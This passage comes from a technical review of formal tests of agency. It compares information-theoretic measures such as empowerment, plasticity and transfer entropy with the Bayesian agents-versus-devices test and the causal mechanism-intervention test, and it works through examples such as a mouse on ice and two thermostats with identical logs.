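Here s and u are the last state and action, s' is the new state, and u' is the system's next action. The policy π gives the probability of u' given s', and q gives its probability for an observer who does not yet know s'. The average of the logarithm is I(S';U'|s,u), the information that the new state carries about the next action. The factor γ, 0.9 in the experiments, gives later gains less weight, and the maximum is over policies.

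Repeatedly applying the equation to any starting estimate leads to the one correct solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The search can ignore policies that choose at random, because for fixed probabilities of the new states, mixing two ways of responding never yields more information than the better of the two. Ten possible new states and four actions still allow more than a million combinations of responses. The algorithm reduces this number by grouping combinations that give each action the same total probability and keeping only the most valuable one in each group.

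The smallest test had two states and two actions, and the actions had more influence in one state than in the other. The algorithm settled on a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. The policy with the most empowerment instead chose at random, with equal odds in one state and odds of one to two in the other.

In a larger test, an agent on a grid could cross a bridge into either of two rooms. In one room its actions made no difference because each led to a random square, and in the other it could move where it chose. The agent that maximised plasticity went to the random room. In a third test, on a five-lane road with random wind, trying to steer off the edge had the lowest value because the agent stayed in the outer lane and received no new information to respond to.

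Empowerment is zero in the smallest test because the algorithm considers only deterministic policies, which always have an actual empowerment of 0. Every policy it finds therefore fails the two-way criterion of Abel and colleagues. The paper was motivated by a related claim that agents need to keep both plasticity and empowerment above critical thresholds if they are to go on learning. For future work, the paper proposes combining plasticity with empowerment and reward, which could favour policies that keep some of each.

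The equation also differs slightly from the directed-information definition. In the early rounds of the smallest test, policies with equal value had different amounts of total plasticity. One reason is that the immediate gain assumes an observer who knows the last state and action, while the original definition assumes one who knows all past actions but not the states. The algorithm needs the probability of every transition in advance, so for now it works only in small worlds with known rules.

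## The Bayesian test and the causal test

Unlike the information measures, the Bayesian and causal tests include a goal. Both build on the ideas of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several ways of predicting what a thing will do. One, the physical stance, uses the laws of physics and the thing's make-up. Another, the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that an observer is right to treat something as an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

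The Bayesian test makes that comparison quantitative. The causal test is based on Dennett's remark that agents are "moved by reasons", and checks whether a system's behaviour changes when the reasons for that behaviour change.

### Rules against goals

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe any system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. As an agent, it has a goal, and its outputs are whatever serves that goal best in its environment, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal to assume, so the test averages over many of each:

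M_d = Σ w_d · d(y|x)

M_g = Σ w_u · π_u(y|x)

P(agent) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs. M_d is the average probability that the rules d give to the observed outputs. M_g is the corresponding average over the goals u, where π_u is the behaviour of an agent that pursues u. The weights w are the observer's prior beliefs and add up to 1 in each sum. The last line is Bayes' rule for an observer who initially considers agent and device equally likely. For almost any behaviour, a large set of rules will contain one that fits, but each rule starts with a small weight.

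Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device side predicts each move using only the kind of cell ahead of the object and the direction of the object's last move. These form 24 combinations, which allow about 3 × 10¹⁴ fixed rules. In each combination, the device side starts each of the four moves at a probability of 1/4, then raises the probability of moves that have already occurred there. If the object makes the same move on six visits to one combination, the successive probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9, which multiply to 1/84.

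The agent side has four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, it calculates the best moves from every square and allows for an unknown rate of mistakes. If the object makes the only best move towards a balloon 19 times in a row, the run has a probability of 1/20 under that goal, or 1/80 after the prior is split equally among the four goals. Under random guessing, the run would have a probability of 1 in 275 billion.

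The scores below are negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the object did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed its goal part-way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
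| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The object's empowerment depends on where it stands, not on which of these things it does, but the Bayesian test does tell them apart. The circling run lasted 25 steps, for which random guessing would score 34.7, and the goals did worse than that. The device side did much better because a lap of four open squares uses only four of the 24 combinations. By the arithmetic above, six such laps would score 17.7.

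The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route. The odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the slow route and 940 to 1 for the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which outweighs the detours.

Following the walls looks more purposeful than circling, and the paper admits that an observer might want to say that the object is avoiding walls. The test strongly favors describing it as a device. But the agent description allowed only the four balloons as goals, so it could not include a goal about walls, and the comparison was rather one-sided.

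In the run with a changed goal, the verdict depends on which kinds of agent the observer allows for. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent side scores 92.1 and the verdict is clearly in favor of the device. Orseau and colleagues therefore added a small chance of switching goals at each step, which falls as the run goes on. This lowered the agent side's score to 30.3 and reversed the verdict.

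Random movement fits neither description. Guessing would score 138.6 over the 100 steps, better than either description, but the test still gives a 92 percent probability of a device. Bayes' rule compares only the explanations that the observer supplies, so the test has to divide the probability between these two. Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds like this one, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes.

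### The mouse on the ice

The causal test requires experiments. Kenton and colleagues explain this mainly with the example of a mouse on slippery ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. One time in four it slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese is still on the right nine times in ten but the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four. If both things change, right is best again. The mouse's empowerment over its position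 is 0.19 bits wherever the cheese is, since moving the cheese does not affect the ice.

This example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues pair each one with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the slip probability, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's usual place.

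The causal test looks for mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms, as a policy does. Mechanisms in nature usually don't respond to one another. For example, towns in one country may lie higher than towns in another, but altitude affects temperature by the same physical law in both.

The experimenters test whether one mechanism affects another by changing the first, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the second changes. For the mouse, this gives arrows to the policy from both the slip probability and the cheese's location. In a sense both arrows point backwards in time, because the mouse chooses before it slips or finds any cheese.

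The next step separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The experimenters cut the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up, and let the mouse learn this. Slipping then no longer matters to the mouse, and its policy stops responding to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese, so there is no link to cut in that case, and the policy still responds to where the cheese is.

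The experimenters also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the policy still responded to the cheese, that response would not depend on what the choice achieves, so the arrow would not count. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks a terminal edge. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points into its mechanism, and a goal, which they call a utility, if one points out of it. Decisions and goals connected by these edges belong to the same agent. If there are no terminal edges, as in a chain where X affects Y and Y affects Z, the procedure finds no agent.

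Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy in every altered world and always settle ties in the same way. Experimenters must be able to impose any fixed mechanism, and the agents must be able to learn of it. Few real systems meet all these conditions, so the result mostly clarifies what an experiment would have to show.

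The procedure can still correct an analysis made on paper. Earlier work had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, in the hope that it would gain nothing by shifting the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually fit such a model to data from past users. If people reacted differently to what they see, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender is therefore influencing people in a goal-directed way. The original diagram did not show this because it left out the mechanisms.

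A theorem by Richens and Everitt, stated in *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, also supports treating adaptation as a sign of a causal model. It concerns agents that learn of each local change to their environment and respond almost as well as possible. For nearly all decision problems that meet certain regularity conditions, such an agent's responses determine an approximate causal model of whatever bears on its goal, or an exact one if the responses are perfect. For example, suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments and an experimenter can set the success rate of one of them. The success rate at which the doctor switches shows how well the doctor expects the other treatment to work.

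However, the theorem requires good responses to every local change, while the causal test requires only some response. A system could pass the causal test with a single well-placed adjustment, even if it had no general model of its surroundings.

### Thermostats and trained policies

The two tests disagree about simple machines. Orseau and colleagues agree with Dennett that a thermostat is a borderline case. "If the room is too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature", so neither description has a clear advantage. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only if its designers are included in the analysis.

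The disagreement is sharper for a learned policy that no longer changes. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. On their account, there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward the network, even though it only reacts to the position on the board.

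Kenton and colleagues argue that most frozen policies are not agents, because they would keep doing the same thing if their actions began to have different effects. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, a frozen network would keep playing to win under the old rules. Training it again under the new rules would produce a different network, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

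The causal test seems a reasonable way to describe a thermostat, but it counts many other things as agents. The knee-jerk reflex would probably have evolved differently if its effects had been different, so the reflex together with the evolution that shaped it would also count as an agent. The Bayesian test has the advantage that an observer can apply it to the object in front of them without knowing its history.

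### Too little to compress

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the Bayesian test. One is that it doesn't work on very small systems. If a system makes a single choice between two options, any description of its policy is already so short that adding a goal can't shorten it.

If the mouse can't tell where the cheese is on a given round, it has only two fixed rules available, always left and always right. Suppose each rule has a weight of 1/2 on the device side, while wanting the cheese, avoiding it and not caring each have a weight of 1/3 on the agent side. The probability that the mouse always goes right is then 1/2 on the device side and, after many rounds, 1/3 on the agent side. The probability that the mouse is an agent settles at 0.4 and stays there however many more rounds the observer watches.

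One possible reply is to use a different comparison. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. They then use the level that predicts the system best. Even one binary choice can give a positive score. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it four times in five scores 0.19 nats (0.28 bits), and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69 nats (1 bit).

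But MacDermott and colleagues' measure no longer compares the goal with a rival rule. A mouse that wants cheese and a simple machine that turns towards the smell of cheese get the same score. So does a mouse that reliably avoids cheese, because the measure counts consistent failure as equally goal-directed. It shows that a goal predicts the behaviour, but not whether a rule would predict it just as well.

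A better reply is to observe the mouse in more situations. If the experimenters sometimes move the cheese to the left and let the mouse know, there are four possible rules but still only three goals, and a mouse that always responds correctly reaches a probability of 0.57. If they also vary the ice, there are 16 rules and the probability rises to 0.84. The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of situations, while the list of goals stays the same. So Kenton and colleagues are right about a mouse in a fixed world, but their objection weakens as the world varies. However, the Bayesian test then requires much the same changes to the ice and the cheese as the causal test.

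### Optimal by accident

The other complaint is that a test based only on what a system actually does might wrongly classify it as an agent when it happens to do the best thing. Kenton and colleagues make this argument using a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

The rock is an unconvincing counterexample. If it can do only one thing, the device and agent hypotheses both predict it perfectly, so the probability that it is an agent stays at its initial value of one half. Orseau and colleagues discuss a clearer case, a falling stone. An observer who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newtonian physics predicts that path more easily.

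McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) raise a more general version of the worry in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They prove that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and believed environment. Their construction uses an environment in which any action other than the one the system takes permanently destroys its chance of success. Strangeness alone can therefore never show that a behaviour lacks a goal. They describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and as a challenge that the Bayesian test would have to overcome.

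The test can meet the challenge by giving contrived goals a low weight. A goal of "do exactly this" has to specify the whole behaviour, so it is no shorter than the competing rule. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that such a goal would ever be a useful explanation. But the result then depends heavily on the weights.

In their most general proposal, Orseau and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. But a single program of fixed length can turn any goal into a rule by working out the best action. If that program is c bits long, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however much evidence there is. They also consider weights that penalise slow programs, which greatly weakens this limit. This gives the agent side an unfair advantage, because its planning is not penalised, and everything may look like an agent.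 Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, which works against the bias but has no deeper justification.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion about goal-directedness in general and take it as a reason to doubt that anyone can measure it objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, where every path is equally good for finding cheese, so aimless wandering fits the goal perfectly. They also ask whether a mouse that heads for the cheese wants this piece or any piece, now or later. The Bayesian test handles this ambiguity fairly well because it adds up the support for all the goals on its list, without having to identify the right one.

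### The causal test also depends on the observer

Kenton and colleagues avoid prior weights, but the modeller still has to choose the variables. In their thermometer example, a model might contain a blueprint, the thermometer made from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out the reading instead, the thermometer becomes the goal.

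Kenton and colleagues find each of these descriptions reasonable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further, concluding that whether there is an agent at all can depend on which plausible set of variables we choose.

The observer must also label some variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition gives no rule for choosing them. They show that the mouse's world can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the drawing with them, although both drawings describe the same causal structure.

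Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer based on repeated play. Suppose a gambler chooses among slot machines round after round. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on the payout in the first, which depends on the machine's odds. If the modeller leaves out the individual rounds, an arrow from the odds to the policy remains. Mechanisms here are whatever stays fixed across many rounds while the outcomes vary. This is a natural way to label systems that learn by repetition, but it is less helpful for a system that can revise its policy after a single surprising event.

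MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer, and describe the causal procedure as theoretical. Unlike the causal test, their measure depends on the situations a system happens to meet, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the world. They suggest that intervening might separate a system's real goals from ones that only happened to fit its behavior.

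### When a group is an agent

Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent has its own goal. When a human and a robot helper share a goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. Conversely, the procedure finds two agents in a common kind of learning system, in which an actor chooses the action that a critic rates most highly and the critic tries to predict the reward. Neither agent is aiming for the reward, although the system as a whole seems to be. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a coarser description would show one agent, but they do not explain when such a description is legitimate.

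*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent if a simpler model that treats the group as one rational decision-maker gives the same predictions as the detailed model, including when experimenters change the mechanisms. The paper proves that the actor and critic together meet this condition, with the reward as their goal.

They call an agent non-trivial only if some change in the other mechanisms alters its behaviour, because anything is a perfect agent for a goal that it satisfies equally well whatever it does. If no member of a group has a policy that ever responds to a change elsewhere, the group can't be a non-trivial agent either, provided that the simpler model distinguishes all the different inputs on which the group acts.

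Exact agreement between models is rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured approximate agreement in a simulation. Five simulated countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the errors with those of a forecast of no change.

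When countries took the median vote, the single-agent model cut the error by 88.6 percent. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, it cut the error by 95.0 percent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model did 9.3 percent worse than the forecast of no change. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute this poor result to the difficulty of learning how citizens' preferences translate into a country's, so it is weak evidence that such a country is not an agent.

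## Five simple systems scored by every test

One-bit systems are small enough to score by hand under every test. In each of the five below, the system's state S and the environment's state E have two possible values:

1. A blinking light switches between on and off at every step. Its surroundings are a fair coin, tossed afresh each time.
2. A weathervane's next position is the wind's present direction. The wind blows from the north or the south and turns with probability 0.1 per step.
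3. A switch changes position whenever a pulse arrives, and a fair coin decides at each step whether one does.
4. A thermostat runs its heater in the next step if the room is cold now, and rests it if the room is warm. One step after the heater runs the room is warm, and one step after it rests the room is cold, except that one time in ten the opposite happens.
5. A relearning thermostat follows the same rule for as long as its heater warms the room. It also keeps a list of the last 50 steps, and reverses its rule if the room was clearly warm more often after the heater rested than after it ran.

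"Cold" and "warm" mean below and above the set temperature. The scores below are new calculations from these rules, not published results.

All five systems fit the two-unit model of Krakauer and colleagues when the system's weights are extreme. The light has an extreme α, the weathervane and the thermostats an extreme β, and the switch an extreme γ. The environment also has weights. A weight of 1.10 on the wind's present direction makes the wind keep that direction nine times in ten, and a weight of 1.10 from the heater to the room gives the room its error rate of one in ten.

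### Working out the scores

Each information score is the difference between two uncertainties:

A* = H(S') − H(S'|S)

A = H(S'|E) − H(S'|S,E)

transfer entropy in = H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,E)

transfer entropy out = H(E'|E) − H(E'|S,E)

In the long run every one of these systems spends half its time in each state, so H(S') is always 1 bit. The other uncertainties, in bits, are:

| System | S' given S | S' given E | S' given S and E | E' given E | E' given S and E |
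|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weathervane | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermostat (both kinds) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |

The light's present state determines its next state, and the coin beside it has no effect. The weathervane's next position is the wind's present direction, and its present position is the wind's previous direction. The wind changes direction one time in ten, so an observer who sees only the vane has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its next position. The switch follows the XOR rule again, so an observer needs both its position and the pulse to predict anything about its next position.

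Without errors in the room's response, the thermostat's heater would run for two steps and rest for two, and the room would follow the same pattern one step behind. Each of the four combinations of heater and room would occur once per cycle. Errors shift the pattern, but the four combinations remain equally common, so the heater's state gives no information about the room at the same moment. It therefore gives no information about the heater's next state, which depends only on the room. The room's next state depends only on the heater, with an error one time in ten.

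For empowerment, S serves as the action and E' as what the system senses. The light, the weathervane and the switch have no effect on E', so they score 0. The thermostat's heater acts on the room through a channel that errs one time in ten, which has a capacity of 0.53 bits. This equals the transfer entropy out because the heater already uses its two states equally often, which maximizes the information such a channel carries. The light would score 1 bit if it could sense whether it was lit, because setting its state would then determine its next reading.

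| System | A* | A | Transfer entropy in | Transfer entropy out | Empowerment | Bayesian test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | device | not an agent |
| Weathervane | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | device | not an agent |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | device | not an agent |
| Thermostat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | undecided | not an agent |
| Relearning thermostat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | undecided | agent |

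The light has the highest possible scores for autonomy, although it neither responds to its surroundings nor affects them. Only the thermostats do both, and they score 0 on A* and A. All five systems would fail a test that required more information to flow out than in, including the thermostats, which take in 1 bit per step and send out about half as much.

The weathervane's scores depend heavily on how steady the wind is. Krakauer and colleagues also ran their model with an environment that keeps its state 98 percent of the time. Systems that closely copied this environment had a high A* and low scores for A and nC. Krakauer and colleagues read this as adaptation, in which information that used to flow in from outside is now internal to the system. But in a wind that steady, the weathervane also has an A* of 0.87 and an inward transfer entropy of 0.13, compared with 0 and 1 in a wind that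 changes at random. The vane copies the wind in the same way in both cases, so the higher A* comes from the steadier wind.

### The Bayesian verdicts

The test of Orseau and colleagues needs a list of rules and a list of goals. A simple choice for the rules is all 16 ways S and E can determine S', each with a weight of 1/16. Suppose the possible goals are to have the environment in one state, to have it in the other, and to move it out of whichever state it is in, each with a weight of 1/3. For a thermostat, these amount to warmth, cold and staying near the set temperature. If two actions are equally good, the agent chooses between them with equal probability.

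The actions of the light, the weathervane and the switch do not affect their environments, so all their actions are equally good for every goal. The agent side therefore treats each action as a coin toss and gives any particular run of 20 steps a probability of about one in a million. The correct rule predicts the run perfectly, so the device side gives it a probability of at least 1/16. The odds in favour of a device are at least 65,536 to 1 after 20 steps, and they double with each further step.

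The thermostat's behaviour rules out two of the goals. A system with the goal of warmth would leave the heater on and keep the room warm 90 percent of the time, but this thermostat keeps it warm only 50 percent of the time. If the agent acts on its latest reading, the goal of staying near the set temperature predicts every move. The probability that the thermostat is an agent then settles at 0.84.

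That figure depends on how many device rules the observer allows. If the observer allows only the four that use the room's state alone, each starts with a weight of 1/4 and the probability of an agent drops to 0.57.

The verdict also depends on what the observer assumes the agent knows. By the time a new heater setting takes effect, the room's temperature has changed from the reading that prompted it. The current setting predicts what the temperature will be by then, so an agent that allowed for the delay would change the setting at every step. The thermostat does this only half the time, so the goal now predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss, and the test classifies it as a device. These results fit Orseau and colleagues' description of the thermostat as "on the knife edge", although here the verdict depends on the modeller's assumptions as well as on the lengths of the two descriptions.

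Even the weathervane's result is less certain than its odds suggest. Orseau and colleagues let a goal refer to the system's own outputs, so an observer could add the goal of pointing with the wind. With this fourth goal, the probability that the weathervane is an agent becomes 0.8 when compared against 16 rules, and 0.5 against the four rules that use only the wind. The same problem arose with the object that turned at walls.

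### The causal verdicts

Under the causal test, an agent is a system that would change its rule if its actions had different effects. If an experimenter wires the light to a door so that the door opens whenever the light is on, the light keeps blinking as before. If the weathervane controls a fan that can turn the wind, it still points wherever the wind last blew. If the switch's position decides whether the next pulse arrives, a pulse still flips it. None of these systems has a way to change its rule, so none is an agent by this test.

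The ordinary thermostat fails because it keeps the same rule when the heater starts to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same of any existing thermostat. In the one-bit version, it gets stuck for an average of ten steps at a time, either cooling a cold room or leaving a warm one alone.

The relearning thermostat passes. Once its list has filled with steps from after the change, the room is clearly warmer when the heater is off, and the thermostat reverses its rule. This response must also pass the two checks for a terminal edge. First, it must remain when the room's temperature no longer affects anything else. In this model the temperature affects only the heater's next state. If the experimenter cut that link and set the heater by coin flips, the list would still show that the room was warmer after the heater was off, and the thermostat would still reverse its stored rule. Second,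 the response must disappear when the heater no longer affects the room. It would, because the room would then be warm equally often whether the heater had been on or off, and the thermostat would not reverse its rule. The heater's state is therefore a decision, and the room's temperature is its goal.

### A longer history changes the thermostat's scores

The scores so far use one present state of the system and one of the environment. Suppose the observer also uses the previous state of each:

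| System and history | A* | A | Transfer entropy in | Transfer entropy out | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, one step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Thermostat, two steps | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Weathervane, one or two steps | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

A* rises because the heater's usual pattern is two steps on and two off. Its next state is the opposite of its state two steps earlier, unless an error occurred in the room's state in between. An observer who knows the last two heater states therefore has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and the transfer entropy into the heater falls to that amount.

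The transfer entropy out falls to 0 because the heater's present state is always the opposite of the room's previous state. An observer who knows the room's last two states already knows the heater's present state, so observing the heater adds no information. Using more than two steps of history changes none of these figures. The light and the switch have the same scores with one step as with two.

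With two steps of history, the thermostat and the weathervane get the same scores on every measure computed from observation. Only empowerment shows that the thermostat affects its surroundings and the weathervane does not. The thermostat's log could have come from a room whose temperature tends to reverse every two steps, with the "heater" just an indicator lamp. No amount of logged data would distinguish the two cases, but an experimenter who forced the lamp on would find that the temperature did not respond.

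In *Quantifying causal influences* (2012), Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues regard this behaviour as a reason not to measure causal strength with transfer entropy. They use an example from Ay and Polani in which two series copy each other perfectly and, like the two four-position wheels, have a transfer entropy of 0 in both directions.

Their alternative is to cut a causal arrow, feed its target random values that have the source's usual frequencies, and measure in bits how far the resulting probabilities differ from the original ones. One of their examples is a vaccine that older people request more often but that works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random, whatever people's age or wishes.

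For the thermostat, cutting the arrow from the heater to the room would leave the room's temperature unrelated to the heater. The strength of that arrow is 0.53 bits however much history the observer has, because it depends only on how the room responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed. For the weathervane, the arrow from the wind has a strength of 1 bit, not 0.47, because the wind determines every position of the vane. The method needs the causal diagram in advance, but an observer who can't tell a heater from an indicator lamp doesn't know the diagram.

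Janzing and colleagues decided against channel capacity because it includes the effects of inputs that rarely or never occur. For the thermostat, the capacity and the arrow's strength are equal. If a timer instead ran the heater at random in one step out of ten, the arrow's strength would fall to 0.21 bits, but the empowerment, which is the channel capacity, would still be 0.53 bits.

Transfer entropy out rises as the thermostat's control gets worse. If the heater does the opposite of what the rule requires in 5 percent of steps, the room's history no longer fully determines the heater's state, and the transfer entropy out is 0.12 bits with any longer history. If the heater ignored the room and switched at random, it would be 0.53 bits.

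Hafez and colleagues' first condition for agency is that the state must not fully determine the action. The careless thermostat also passes this condition, while the reliable one fails it. The vanishing outflow also explains why the thermostat fails Abel and colleagues' two-way criterion when judged on its actual policy but passes when judged on its potential empowerment.

### Two thermostats with the same record

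While the heater warms the room, the two thermostats do the same thing in every situation. The relearning thermostat would reverse its rule by mistake only after a long run of errors, which is too unlikely to appear in a log of ordinary length. Their logs therefore follow the same probabilities.

Any score calculated from those probabilities must be the same for both thermostats, because the probabilities are identical. This includes A*, A and transfer entropy with any length of history, as well as every way of dividing them into unique, shared and synergistic parts. The result holds whenever the observer records only the heater and the room.

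State interventions also fail to distinguish the two thermostats if the experimenter makes them before any relearning. Opening a window to chill either room for one step makes its heater come on, and forcing either heater on warms its room nine times in ten. Empowerment, the causal version of A* and Bourrat's Â all rely on such interventions, so they give the two thermostats equal scores.

A state intervention repeated for long enough can become a mechanism intervention, like changing the mouse's ice for every round. Suppose the experimenter overrides the room's temperature at every step, cooling the room whenever the heater has just run and warming it whenever the heater has been off. After 50 steps, the relearning thermostat has good evidence that its heater cools the room, and it reverses its rule.

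LuValle and colleagues' two controllers have equal information scores but opposite success rates. The scores are equal because they measure how strongly two variables are related, regardless of which value goes with which. An observer could immediately tell the controllers apart by comparing the signals with the outcomes in the log, so this is a related but weaker example than the thermostats, whose logs are identical.

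*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues more generally that an observer cannot tell whether a system is an agent from its behaviour alone, and must also understand what the system could do under different conditions. The paper compares this to poker, where the best player can still lose through bad luck. It does not count a thermostat as a true agent, because a thermostat has no internal dynamics for weighing alternatives and "merely reacts". The relearning thermostat also merely reacts on an ordinary day, and its extra capacity shows only when the heater changes.

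A mechanism intervention separates the ordinary thermostat from the relearning one only if the observer checks whether the thermostat's rule has changed, as the causal test does. After the heater starts to cool the room, the ordinary thermostat still runs it when the room is cold, while the relearning one comes to run it when the room is warm. Once the relearning is over, the long-run information scores of both are again 0, 0, 1, 0.53 and 0.53, because reversing a rule swaps the labels "on" and "off", which does not change any of these quantities.

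The Bayesian test can also use the new record. The ordinary thermostat now does the opposite of what staying near the set temperature requires, so its old rule predicts its behavior better than that goal does. The relearning thermostat has broken its old rule but again acts as the goal requires. Both verdicts were undecided before, but now the ordinary thermostat is classed as a device and the relearning one as an agent, unless the list of rules includes a rule for relearning.

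### Looking inside the learner

The argument assumes that S is only the state of the heater. The relearning thermostat also has its list, and an observer who can read the list and counts it as part of the system will get different scores. Each entry records what the heater did and whether the room was warm afterwards, and 49 of the 50 entries carry over at each step. The heater's first two states hold 1 bit each, its later states follow from the room's, and each of the 49 outcomes adds 0.47 bits, so the list's A* is about 25 bits, compared with 0 for the heater alone. Adding variables to a system never lowers A*, so the relearning thermostat as a whole scores at least 25, while the ordinary thermostat still scores 0.

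This separates the pair for the wrong reason. An ordinary thermostat that stored the same list but never used it would also score about 25 bits, even though it would keep heating by the old rule however much evidence it collected.

Abel and colleagues' plasticity comes closer to the causal test when it is computed with the system's policy in place of its actions. Neither thermostat changes its policy in ordinary operation, so both score 0. But Abel and colleagues define plasticity relative to a set of possible environments, and point out that an experimenter's interventions on one environment can generate that set.

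Suppose one of the environments contains a hidden coin toss that decides at the start whether the heater warms or cools the room. The result of the toss can be inferred from the relearning thermostat's eventual policy, so its observations pass at least 1 bit of information to its policy. The ordinary thermostat's policy never changes, so it scores 0 whether or not it keeps a list. Here a score in bits does separate the two thermostats, because the coin toss builds a mechanism intervention into the environment.

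## Whether watching a system is enough or its mechanism must be probed

The ordinary thermostat and the relearning one produce the same log, although only the relearning one would adapt if its heater began to cool the room. Researchers disagree about whether a test of agency should distinguish them. Some score only the system's recorded behaviour, as in Krakauer and colleagues' individuality scores and Seth's regressions. Others hold that influence can be detected only by intervening on the system, as in Bourrat's revision of individuality and the causal test. These last two methods require either experiments or a reliable model of the mechanism.

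### One record from two mechanisms

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example of two mechanisms that an observer can't tell apart. Two on-off units are always in opposite states, and both change at every step. Each unit could be copying the other's last state, or it could be reversing its own and ignoring its neighbour. Both mechanisms produce the same alternation, and transfer entropy is 0 in both directions, as with the two four-position wheels.

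An experimenter can separate the cases by setting the units. Ay and Polani define the information flow from A to B, with S held fixed, as:

flow(A→B|Ŝ) = Σ p(s) p(a|ŝ) p(b|â,ŝ) log₂ [p(b|â,ŝ) / q(b|ŝ)]

The sum runs over all values of A, B and S. A hat marks a value that the experimenter sets, and q(b|ŝ) is the average of p(b|â,ŝ) over the settings of A. If the values were observed rather than set, the measure would be conditional mutual information. The flow from one unit to the other is 1 bit if the units copy each other and 0 if each reverses its own state.

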